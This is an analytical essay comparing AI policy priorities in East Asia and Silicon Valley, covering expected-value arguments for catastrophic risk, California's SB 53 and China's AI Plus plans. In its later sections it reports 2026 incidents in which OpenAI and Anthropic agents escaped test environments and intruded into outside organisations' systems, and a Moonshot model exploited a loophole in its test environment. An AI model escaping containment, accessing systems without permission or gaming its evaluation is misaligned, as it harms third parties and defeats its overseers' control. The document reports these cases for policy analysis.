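# AI priorities in East Asia and Silicon Valley: health, equity, the environment and catastrophic risk

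## What is being compared

Artificial intelligence (AI) refers to computer techniques that let machines write text, recognise images, make predictions and carry out tasks that once needed a person. Since ChatGPT, a chatbot, appeared in late 2022, governments, companies and researchers have argued over what AI policy should put first. According to one common account, governments and institutions in East Asia judge AI by what it does for health, equity and the environment, while the people who build the most capable systems, around San Francisco, worry about disasters that have not happened, such as an engineered plague or a machine that no one can switch off.

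The philosopher Peter Hershock offers a hopeful comparison in *Is the AI Future Here?* He contrasts the talk of elder care and cooperation he heard at the 2025 Tzu Chi Forum, a Buddhist charity's conference in Hong Kong, with a "prevalent doomsayer scenario" in which AI drives humanity to extinction. Journalists and policy analysts make the comparison differently. Lily Kuo (2026), in *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls*, contrasts Silicon Valley's fear of an AI that starts a nuclear war with how Beijing might respond, by pulling the plug, blacking out the internet and arresting whoever was responsible. Kyle Chan (2026), in *China is scared of AI*, writes that fear of extinction is neither central to Chinese AI policymaking nor part of Chinese tech culture.

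These writers agree about Silicon Valley but disagree about the East. Hershock describes people who want AI to look after old people. Chan describes officials who fear deepfakes of political leaders, chatbots that give the wrong answer about Taiwan or Tiananmen Square, and unrest that could topple the Communist Party. Almost none of these fears concern health, equity or the environment, so evidence for Chan's account does little to support Hershock's.

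### The two sides

Silicon Valley here means the AI companies, researchers and funders around San Francisco, including OpenAI, Anthropic, people who study how AI systems might fail, and donors who pay for some of that research. The group is divided. Some members warn of catastrophe, while others helped persuade the US government that it was in a race with China. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces that history back to 2017.

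The US government is a separate actor, and under President Donald Trump it opposes most AI regulation. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order telling the attorney general to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast, *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026). His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that the United States would reject any "centralized control and global governance" of AI, according to AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that companies slow their most advanced work together. China's foreign ministry called the idea "fearmongering", and Trump denounced efforts to constrain AI as a "sick conspiracy" that would only help China. Channing Lee observes in *Is China Having an AI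 Safety Debate?* (2026) that Trump appeared to side with Beijing against restraint on this question.

Federal policy also changes, and it is not the only American policy. In *AI's Great Power Paradox*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, Emmie Hine describes how the Biden administration issued a Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and how Trump's second administration then turned away from equity. Several states have kept legislating regardless, ABC News reported in June 2026 in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*.

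The European Union's AI Act of 2024 bans some uses of AI, sets requirements for systems that help decide who gets a job or a loan, and adds further requirements for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". Treating that law as evidence about the West as a whole would make Silicon Valley look far more regulated than it is.

Other Americans work on discrimination and labour. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru showed in 2018 that commercial face-analysis programs misjudged the sex of darker-skinned women much more often than that of lighter-skinned men, and a large field of research has grown around such findings. Matt Sheehan (2024) notes in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* that some people in AI policy regard talk of catastrophe as a distraction from present harms such as biased sentencing algorithms. American philanthropy also funds such causes. The Patrick J. McGovern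 Foundation has helped steer more than $500 million to groups working on public health and other social aims, according to Eco-Business' *Q&A*. American candidates of both parties campaigned in 2026 on job losses, electricity bills and children's safety, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026). The contrast with East Asia would be considerably smaller if the question were what Americans in general worry about.

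East Asia is not a single unit either. China is a one-party state and the main rival of the United States in AI. Japan and South Korea are democracies and American treaty allies. Taiwan is a democracy that Beijing claims as its own territory, and that dispute affects what counts as AI harm. The China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and political language, examined sample questions for testing Chinese chatbots. A body involved in drafting the national standard had helped to write them. One example of "undermining national unity" in the questions is Taiwan's democratisation. In Taiwan, volunteers tune language models to answer disinformation, and a speaker in a conversation on the transcript archive SayIt (2023) counted OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies "that we work with".

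South Korea fits the contrast badly for another reason. In 2024 it hosted the AI Seoul Summit, where leading companies pledged safeguards for their largest models, and Zhipu became the first Chinese company to sign. Chinese scientists also differ from the stereotype. Wen Gao, who has lectured the Communist Party's Politburo on AI, co-wrote a 2021 paper on artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that would match people at most intellectual work. He and his co-authors argued that if such a system began improving itself, the "default result will inevitably be catastrophic" without adequate countermeasures. Extending findings about one government, company or scientist in the region to "the East" therefore takes further evidence.

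### Near-term, catastrophic and speculative harm

A near-term harm is one that present AI systems cause or could cause within a few years, such as fraud, discrimination or job loss. Catastrophic risk is the chance that AI contributes to mass death, a collapse of vital systems or a permanent loss of human control. A harm can be both near-term and catastrophic, since the first term refers to timing and the second to size.

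Cyberattack is the clearest case. In 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under China's industry ministry, tested 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.AI. Non-experts obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, according to AI Safety in China, and 9.5% of outputs could do real damage without any changes. Anyone could already download these models. An attack on a power grid or a hospital network could, at worst, be a catastrophe by any sensible definition. According to Chan, China's state security chief warned in 2026 that AI-led attacks now threaten critical infrastructure, and Silicon Valley's safety researchers would probably agree.

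CAICT's staff have also proposed ranking risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology, rather than by dates alone. Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries rank as a medium priority because they are likely but relatively mild. Loss of control over AGI ranks as "medium-low" because, although very severe, it is unlikely in the near term and depends on technology that does not yet exist. A researcher in San Francisco who thought loss of control was likely within five years could use the same method and rank it at the top. Some of the apparent difference in values between the two places may therefore be a disagreement about probability.

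"Speculative" is the most contested of these words. A harm is speculative when the case for it rests on reasoning about future systems, with little or no record of past cases. That definition describes only the evidence, but in debate the word usually also implies that the reasoning is idle, which is why people who work on catastrophic risk object to it. They can point out that governments plan for a full nuclear war between two armed powers even though no one has seen one. Their critics can answer that an argument without past cases is hard to check, and that it draws money and attention away from people whom AI is hurting now.

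There are also more real cases now of AI systems acting outside the limits that people had set. In July 2026, OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A US firm, Frontier Security, found that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had exploited a loophole in its own test environment, according to The Korea Times' *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026). Neither incident came close to causing mass death, and the claim that such an escape could lead to a permanent loss of control still rests on argument.

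Predictions of benefit can be speculative too. Hershock asks whether care robots could engage old people in ways that feel empathetic to them and suit their culture, and he leaves the question open. If a lack of past cases counts against a predicted harm, it should count equally against a predicted benefit, such as a cure or a robot carer.

### Benefits pursued, harms feared, harms regulated

It helps to consider separately which benefits each actor pursues, which harms it fears, and which harms it regulates. The popular contrast pairs East Asian governments' hopes with Silicon Valley's fears, which would make almost any two groups look different. Amodei, who asked for a slower pace in 2026, had predicted in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that AI could compress decades of progress in biology and medicine into a few years, and Chinese officials have many fears of their own.

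The priorities of China's central government do not fit this comparison neatly. Its main programme, AI Plus, aims to spread AI through the whole economy. When Sheehan explained it to the journalist Derek Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, his examples were manufacturing and scientific research. The programme may well include health, equity and the environment, but showing this requires evidence from the plans and budgets. In September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay on AI's dangers that put damage to social stability first and cyberthreats second. Catherine Thorbecke points out in *AI Armageddon looks different from China* that the essay did not mention human extinction. Worry about lost jobs has also risen sharply among the public and apparently among senior officials, according to Sheehan in *China is getting worried about AI & jobs*.

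The rules address some of these fears closely and others hardly at all. Developers must register and test most new public-facing models, label AI-generated content and limit how humanlike chatbots behave. The rules do much less about loss of control. According to a summary by the translator Jeffrey Ding in his newsletter ChinAI, the Chinese law professor Zhang Linghan has described a system for frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time) that depends mainly on researchers' ethics and quick reports to the government. It does not require regular red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Xi Jinping spoke of "loss of control" in July 2026, but regulators had not yet written much binding law about it.

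The gap between fear of AI and regulation of it is wider in the United States, because the people with the strongest fears run companies and laboratories, and most of the people who could legislate do not share those fears. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, credits China with the world's most extensive and detailed AI regulations, and the United States with the deeper tradition of technical research on frontier safety. China would therefore seem more cautious if judged by its number of statutes, though the United States probably would if judged by its number of research papers on loss of control.

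### Anquan: one word for safety and security

Comparison is also difficult because the Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both "safety" and "security". In English, "AI safety" usually means preventing accidents, misuse and loss of control, while "security" means protecting a system or a state from attack. A Chinese official who speaks of AI *anquan* may mean any of these, or the control of political content. Sheehan and Ding both write "safety/security" where the context does not show which is meant.

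The Chinese word *anquan* can mean "safety" or "security", and the translator's choice affects what foreign readers believe. In July 2024 the Communist Party's leaders called for oversight systems to ensure the *anquan* of AI. The official English text used "safety", where translations of some earlier documents had used "security", as AI Safety in China noted in its review of that year. Sheehan noted that the clause appears near food and drug safety, biosecurity and disaster relief, and that the document deals with AI-generated content elsewhere. He concluded that the leaders had large-scale threats to public safety in mind, though which threats remained unclear.

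The China Media Project drew nearly the opposite conclusion from other texts. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed a pledge on AI *anquan*, which Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, read as a sign of consensus with developers abroad. Three months later, China's internet regulator released standards on AI *anquan*, to which ten of those companies had contributed. The standards name 31 main risks, with violations of "core socialist values" at the top, and require developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. The China Media Project treats the standards as a fair guide to what the signatories meant. That inference seems too strong, since a company can obey a censorship rule and also worry about losing control of its models. But the objection does show that concern about catastrophe can't be measured by counting mentions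 of "AI safety" in Chinese documents.

Even an institution's name can change in translation. China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes is called the China AI Safety and Development Association in English. According to DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?*, its Chinese name translates as the "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", which puts development first for the home audience. The only reliable way to avoid being misled by such labels is to check which risks a text lists and which tests it requires.

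### The evidence a fair comparison needs

Plans, speeches and standards are the easiest evidence to find and to misread. They need to be checked in the original language and compared with texts of the same kind, such as a ministry's plan with another government's, or one scientist's warning with another's. Binding rules are stronger evidence because they impose burdens, but they are weak evidence of what worries people who cannot make law.

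Spending can show priorities that may not appear in speeches. In 2023 the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao joined Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others in asking large companies to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety, and firms on both sides of the Pacific can be compared against that figure. Public spending on hospitals, poorer regions or cleaner power can similarly be used to check claims about East Asia's priorities. Opinion surveys can test whether ordinary people's priorities show the same contrast, but fear may affect their answers. According to Lawfare, reprisals have made open criticism of state surveillance rarer in China.

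The last thing to compare is conduct, meaning what governments enforce and what companies test, publish, delay or release. CAICT withholds the names of most of the models in its published results, as ChinAI notes, so a thin public record in China does not prove that no one is testing. Conduct also complicates the picture of a fearful Silicon Valley. The leading American companies warn that AI systems that build better AI systems could slip out of human control, but as Chan writes, they are concentrating their efforts on building such systems.

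## How Silicon Valley came to put catastrophic risk first

The worry that AI could cause a catastrophe is much older than the AI companies, though some critics take the companies' warnings for a sales pitch. The computer pioneers Alan Turing and I. J. Good wrote in the 1950s and 1960s about machines that might surpass people. The worry became a priority because many people around San Francisco accepted a calculation from moral philosophy, which implied that an unprecedented disaster could deserve more effort than diseases that kill people every day.

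### The expected-value argument

An expected value is an average over possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by its probability. To estimate how many lives a piece of safety work will save in expectation, one multiplies three numbers:

value of the effort = probability of catastrophe × people affected × share of the risk that the effort removes

Suppose, purely for illustration, that AI has a 1% chance of killing all 8 billion people now alive. The expected loss is 80 million lives. A research programme that cut this risk from 1% to 0.999% would save 80,000 lives in expectation. A health programme certain to save 100,000 people would do more good.

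The ranking depends on the inputs. The research programme ranks above the health programme once it removes more than 1/800 of the risk, and counting people not yet born changes the result by several orders of magnitude. All figures below are illustrative.

| Case | Probability | People affected | Share of risk removed | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1% | 8 billion | 0.1% | 80,000 |
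| More effective research | 1% | 8 billion | 1% | 800,000 |
| More effective research, less likely catastrophe | 0.1% | 8 billion | 1% | 80,000 |
| Future generations counted | 1% | 100 trillion | 0.1% | 1 billion |

The health programme is certain to save 100,000 people. In the starting case, the research has a one in 100,000 chance of saving everyone and otherwise saves no one. Anyone who ranks options by expected value alone must rate the two as close, because they save similar numbers of people on average. Someone who distrusts very long shots can reject that conclusion, and some philosophers defend doing so.

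In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom counted future people in the case for reducing extinction risk. If Earth can support a billion people at a time for another billion years, the future holds at least 10 quadrillion (10^16) lives. Lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point would then be worth at least 100 million lives. Bostrom proposed a rule of thumb, "maxipok", which is to maximise the probability of an OK outcome, meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He defined existential catastrophe as the extinction of intelligent life originating on Earth or the permanent, drastic loss of its potential.

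In *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill applied the method to AI. Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future matter greatly when we choose what to do now, and the "strong" version holds that they matter most. Greaves and MacAskill assumed at least a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe this century and supposed that $1 billion of well-chosen spending would reduce that risk by a hundredth. Even on their most cautious estimate of the future population, 10^14 lives, every $100 would do as much good as saving 100 lives. They estimated that $100 spent on bed nets against malaria saves 0.025 lives.

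If one keeps Greaves and MacAskill's figures but counts only the 8 billion people alive today, the order reverses. A billion dollars of safety work saves 80,000 lives in expectation, and a billion dollars of bed nets saves 250,000. On these numbers, the case for putting safety work first depends entirely on future generations. But Greaves and MacAskill chose a 0.1% probability of catastrophe to be conservative, and they note that experts tend to put it between 1% and 10%. At 1%, safety work saves 800,000 people alive today in expectation, more than bed nets do. A person in San Francisco who thinks catastrophe is fairly likely within a decade or two therefore doesn't need longtermism to put it first. That belief depends mostly on how fast one expects AI to improve.

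The longtermist version needs further assumptions. It requires almost no "pure time preference", which means giving a benefit less weight merely because it comes later. Greaves and MacAskill concede that even a modest discount would defeat the argument. Philosophers mostly reject such discounting, but in one survey of economists who specialise in discounting, only 38% agreed on a rate of zero. The case for preventing extinction also usually depends on the view that it is bad if happy people never come to exist, which many philosophers deny. Greaves and MacAskill answer that AI catastrophes need not involve extinction. For example, an authoritarian government could use advanced AI to make its rule permanent. The future population would be large whether or not this happened, but if it did, those people would live under that government.

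### Multiplying guessed probabilities

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, David Thorstad (2023) accepts most of the longtermists' moral assumptions but disputes their calculations. Bostrom's millionth of a percentage point refers to a reduction in risk over a billion years. Thorstad calculates that for humanity to have even that small a chance of lasting so long, the risk in each century would have to fall to nearly one in a million. Many longtermists put this century's risk at 15 to 20%. A reduction that sounds tiny would therefore be an enormous achievement, and it would depend on people who will live millions of years from now.

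Thorstad also points out that people who escape one catastrophe remain exposed to all the others. He reworked a published estimate in which, under one model, a $250 billion programme against engineered pandemics cost $18 to $50 per year of life saved. Once he allowed for a 20% risk of extinction per century from all causes, the cost rose to between $7,100 and $20,000, compared with roughly $100 for the best work in global health. Oddly, this means that removing any single danger is worth less the more dangerous one thinks the future is. Longtermists can avoid this result by arguing that risk will fall to a very low level if humanity gets through the next few centuries, but nobody can check that prediction either. Thorstad's objections barely affect the version of the argument that counts only people now alive.

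Estimating the probability is a problem for both versions. Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that there is "no hard quantitative evidence" on the cost-effectiveness of AI safety work. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that forecasters of extinction by AI are guessing, because they have neither a set of similar past events nor a tested theory. By contrast, an insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, and an astronomer can extrapolate from thousands of small asteroid impacts to large ones.

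Their guesses differ widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, whose participants spent months trying to persuade each other, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median "superforecaster", someone with a strong record of predicting ordinary political and economic events, gave 0.38%. In the starting case above, the research programme would save 240,000 lives if the chance is 3% and about 30,000 if it is 0.38%, compared with 100,000 for the health programme.

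A forecaster's good record on other questions doesn't show that their estimates of rare disasters are reliable. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who are both perfectly accurate, except that one never gives a probability below 1%. It would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to show that this one is worse, so a habit of exaggerating the probability of rare disasters could go unnoticed forever. Narayanan and Kapoor accept such forecasting as an academic exercise but object to its use in public policy, because a government that restricts what people may do owes them a reason they can examine.

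Bostrom had anticipated part of this. He granted that estimates of existential risk "rely heavily on subjective judgment", but denied that a risk is negligible because it is hard to quantify. He wrote that a cave is unsafe if you can't tell whether it holds a hungry lion. The comparison only partly supports his point, since people know that lions exist and sometimes live in caves. But he is right that a government can't avoid the problem by declining to pick a number, because if it does nothing, it is acting as though the risk were small.

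### From philosophy to funding, pledges and law

The argument attracted funding through effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good. Greaves and MacAskill wrote that in 2020 Open Philanthropy was the only major foundation that made the risks of superintelligent AI a key focus, and that it spent less than $30 million a year on them. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), a position paper from the European campaign group AlgorithmWatch, puts the foundation's total funding for AI safety research at $336 million, citing a 2023 overview. According to *Democratising Risk*, philanthropists have given hundreds of millions of dollars to institutions that study existential risk in general.

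These sums are small for the AI industry but large for a small academic field. They paid for researchers, fellowships and policy staff, which may have mattered more than the totals suggest. Loi and colleagues cite a fellowship, funded by Open Philanthropy, that placed Max Katz in the office of Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich later became one of four senators who led the US Senate's forums on AI policy. This is good evidence of access but weaker evidence of influence, because Heinrich might have held the same views without Katz.

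In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published the Statement on AI Risk, signed by leading AI scientists and company chief executives. Its single sentence, quoted in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), calls for reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" to be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement gives no probability and proposes no policy, so people with very different plans could easily sign it. Within months the subject had reached the White House and Downing Street, and in November the British government held a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park.

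The companies then turned the concern into procedures. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each published a safety framework in 2023 or 2024. Each company named the capabilities that would worry it, such as real help with making a biological weapon, and committed to testing for them and adding safeguards if a model passed a threshold. These frameworks were voluntary, and each company could rewrite its own.

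California tried to make some of this compulsory. In 2024 Senator Scott Wiener, who represents San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047, which would have required developers to set up safety programmes before training any model that cost at least $100 million in computing power. An analysis by the California State Assembly said the bill targeted models so advanced that they were "not yet known to exist", in effect acknowledging that the harm was speculative. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. He then convened a group of experts, who recommended transparency, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers, according to the AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*.

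Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, followed those recommendations. TechNet, an industry association, opposed the bill unless it was amended, according to the California State Assembly's analysis. Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that lobbying by technology companies weakened the bill, which lost safety and liability provisions. Newsom signed it in September 2025.

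The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an online archive of AI laws, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to either of two outcomes in a single incident:

- death or serious injury to more than 50 people
- more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property

The model must also have done one of the following:

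- given expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or done something that would count as murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person had done it
- evaded the control of its developer or user

The definition excludes information already publicly available elsewhere in much the same form, lawful activity by the federal government, and harm from a combination of programs if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

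SB 53's threshold of fifty casualties is far below the world's population of 8 billion. A single attack on a hospital network could qualify, so the law covers many near-term dangers that officials in Beijing also fear. But the words "single incident" exclude harm that builds up across many small cases. A model that wrongly rejected a million loan applicants would not create a catastrophic risk under SB 53, however much they lost in total. Other laws may deal with those losses, but the definition reflects a choice about which harms call for special rules.

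California's SB 53 mostly requires AI companies to disclose how they manage catastrophic risk and lets them decide how to manage it. The law applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework, and send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of models. All covered developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum penalty for one violation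 is 0.2% of a year's revenue.

### Investors who want to go faster

Much of Silicon Valley never accepted this order of priorities. In October 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, in which he argued that slowing AI down would lead to deaths that AI could have prevented. People who hold this view often call themselves accelerationists. Loi and colleagues observe that such rhetoric shares longtermism's interest in the far future and is merely more hopeful about it.

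The two camps use similar arithmetic. In the starting case above, suppose the rules needed to remove one thousandth of the risk also delayed a new medicine, and 100,000 people died waiting for it. The rules would then do more harm than good in expectation. This is a fair challenge to anyone who proposes a delay, but it depends on an estimate of how many lives faster AI would save, and that estimate is no better founded than the estimated probability of catastrophe.

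Peter Thiel, another prominent investor, argues instead that technology has been stagnating, and he uses the word "apocalyptic" for the threat of a world government that might hold it back further. Fear of catastrophe in Silicon Valley can therefore support opposite policies, depending on which catastrophe a person has in mind.

### Does talk of catastrophe distract from present harm?

The other main group of dissenters thinks discussing catastrophic risk harms people now. In June 2023 *Nature*'s editors urged readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna made a similar case in *Scientific American*. These critics often add that the talk suits technology companies, which would rather discuss a future superintelligence than biased software they have already sold. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the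 *Nature* editorial, asks why people should not care about both.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether concern about one AI risk crowds out concern about another. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, most of them American and 1,500 British, and registered their hypotheses in advance. Some participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in tone would not distort the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely the outcomes were within ten years, and how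 much they would matter.

Stories about extinction made people more worried about extinction but did not consistently reduce their concern about immediate harms. On a five-point scale, ratings of AI's capability to cause extinction rose by 0.28 in the first study and 0.25 in the third. The only sign of distraction came in the second study, where people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That result narrowly missed statistical significance once Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests, and it did not appear in the third and largest study. Participants in that study rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read.

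This is strong evidence against the idea that a reader who worries about extinction stops caring about discrimination. It is weaker evidence about institutions, because participants read a handful of headlines once and answered straight away, whereas a foundation or a legislature divides a limited budget over many years. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models (2026)* notes this limit and lists agenda-setting, funding, expertise and regulatory attention as open questions.

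Evidence that concern about existential risk distracts from present harms is thin. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk (2025)* examines this argument premise by premise. One premise is that talk of existential risk brings hype and investment to AI. Even if such talk and investment rose together, ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both, and more investment would not by itself stop anyone from dealing with present harms. To show distraction, one would need to find money or legislative time that would otherwise have gone to a problem such as biased hiring software. Nobody seems to have shown convincingly that this has or hasn't happened.

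In the AlgorithmWatch paper, Loi and colleagues take long-term risks seriously but object to the reasoning used to rank them. First, they see technological determinism in it, because people assume that superintelligence is coming and ask how to survive it, when citizens could still decide whether anyone should build it. Second, they object to false precision, for much the same reasons as Narayanan and Kapoor. Third, they argue that the mathematics only appears neutral, because it can count trillions of future lives but not a violation of someone's dignity, which puts rights at a disadvantage from the start. They add that longtermists favour risks with short, easily modelled causes. Human rights abuses could erode democracy until governments can't cooperate against any serious threat, and Loi and colleagues find this route to collapse about as plausible as a disobedient AI. They acknowledge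 that longtermists' supposed bias towards easily modelled risks needs empirical research.

I think the point about rights is the strongest of these, because it would still hold if the data were better. The criticism of counting "virtually infinite" future generations is sound too, but it doesn't apply to people who expect a catastrophe within their own lifetimes and count only those alive today.

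Loi and colleagues also suspect a commercial motive. They argue that extinction is a convenient risk for a company to discuss, because either AI stays under control and profits continue, or it does not and profits no longer matter. If talk of catastrophe were merely convenient, one would expect companies to welcome laws about it, yet *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes SB 53 as a law that OpenAI had opposed. A cynic could reply that binding rules cost companies more than warnings do, which fits the record reasonably well.

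### What the 2026 incidents change

OpenAI changed its position after its agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had also left their test environments and entered the systems of three outside organisations without permission, as Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports.

Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the OpenAI case, and Wiener calls the choice of a narrower law a mistake. The law's text suggests two reasons the case fell outside it. Loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, so the law did not require a report when an AI system escaped and hurt nobody. The intrusion also came nowhere near the law's thresholds for a catastrophe.

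Agents at two leading companies have now left the limits set for them and done something illegal to outsiders, so this risk is no longer speculative. The incidents happened during tests, when one would hope that people were watching closely. They also weaken the objection that researchers have no past cases to study. Researchers can begin to ask how often agents escape, how long it takes someone to notice and which safeguards fail.

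An escape would end in extinction only if the agents also kept running while people tried to stop them, acquired some means of killing on an enormous scale, and defeated every attempt to respond. The probability of extinction by this route is the probability of the escape multiplied by the probability of each later step, given the steps before it. Someone who thought such an escape had an even chance of ever happening, and then learned that one had happened, should at most double their estimate of the risk of extinction if nothing else changed, so a tiny estimate would still be tiny.

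An intrusion that went unnoticed for days would also be a reason to raise the estimate for the next step, and one that staff shut down quickly would be a reason to lower it. But nobody died in these cases, and the companies later disclosed what had happened, so people had not permanently lost control. The incidents are direct evidence about containment and security, but only weak evidence about the risk that AI ends humanity.

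In August, OpenAI asked California for amendments that address the part of the risk that has now been documented. They would require developers to monitor frontier models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past a third party's security and expose its confidential data. OpenAI also asked for stronger protection against models that get around a developer's own controls. Amodei's call for a slower pace came a few weeks later and went much further.

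## How East Asian governments write AI into national plans and laws

In August 2025, China's central government set targets for how widely people and firms should use AI. Its programme, AI Plus, is mostly a list of uses, with a short passage on risks near the end. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan have each passed a general AI law, but China has not. Chinese regulators have preferred narrow rules, each aimed at one problem such as deepfakes. Sheehan told Colville (2024), in *How China Thinks About AI Safety*, that regulators worry a broad law would take so long to write that it would be out of date by the time it was finished.

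All four governments promise social benefits from AI. Promises backed by a target, a responsible office, money or a penalty are better evidence of their priorities than the preambles are.

### From the State Council to a clinic in Chongqing

China's cabinet, the State Council (2025), named six fields in which AI should spread:

- science and technology, such as large models for research
- industry, which includes farming and services as well as factories
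- consumption, from AI phones and household robots to apps that offer companionship
- people's livelihoods, meaning jobs, schools, health, culture and care
- governance, which ranges from city services and policing to pollution monitoring
- global cooperation, including help for poorer countries

China's State Council wants the "penetration rate" of new smart devices and AI agents to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. It wants the country to have fully entered the stage of an "intelligent economy and smart society" by 2035. The State Council does not define the penetration rate, so it is unclear whether 70% refers to people, companies or machines. It attaches no budget and leaves coordination to the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency.

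Chinese officials treat a document with gaps like these as a signal, though an American law with the same gaps would achieve little. In *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?*, Sheehan describes the process as "call-and-response". The leadership announces that a technology matters, and officials who act on it can expect better performance marks and faster promotion. Companies and investors follow, hoping for subsidies. In response to the national AI plan of 2017, a district police bureau in Beijing spent 2.75 million yuan ($437,000) on software that tracks people on camera, and a development zone in Nanjing put 8 billion yuan ($1.3 billion) into an AI investment fund.

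The 15th Five-Year Plan, which sets national goals for 2026 to 2030, raised the programme's status. The legislature passed the plan in March 2026, according to MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026). In EUCLERA's English translation, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, a box in the chapter on spreading digital technology repeats the six fields. Martin Chorzempa, an economist who contributed to DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), counted 52 mentions of AI, compared with six in the previous plan. Ministries and provinces then write their own plans, which guide funding and the evaluation of officials, according to *China Essentials* (2026), a briefing from MERICS, a German institute that studies China.

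The ministries' plans include numerical targets. In September 2025, according to a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the NDRC and the energy regulator called for at least five specialised models in industries such as power grids and coal, at least ten demonstration projects and 100 typical uses. In December, eight government bodies issued a plan for manufacturing, also translated by CSET, the *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*, under which they will select 1,000 benchmark enterprises. The Ministry of Education's *“AI + Education” Action Plan* (2026) cites the State Council's document as part of its basis.

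AI-assisted diagnosis appears in both national and municipal plans. The State Council asks officials to promote it "in an orderly fashion". The Five-Year Plan narrows the aim to primary-level institutions, such as township hospitals and neighbourhood clinics. Chongqing, a municipality of more than 30 million people, adopted the same aim in its municipal government's AI Plus plan, *重庆市推动“人工智能+”行动方案* (2025). The plan adds traditional Chinese medicine and makes the city's health commission and its development and reform commission responsible. But it sets no numerical targets for catching illnesses earlier or avoiding mistakes.

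Chongqing did set adoption targets: 70% penetration by 2026, a year ahead of the national deadline, and 80% by 2027. It also changed the incentives of state-owned firms. When the city assesses these firms, it will add back to profit any AI spending that qualifies as research expenditure, so a manager who spends 10 million yuan this way will not be marked down for the lower profit. By July 2026 the city had set goals for 2030 in the Chongqing Municipal Government's *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026), including penetration above 90% and a core "intelligent economy" industry worth more than 250 billion yuan.

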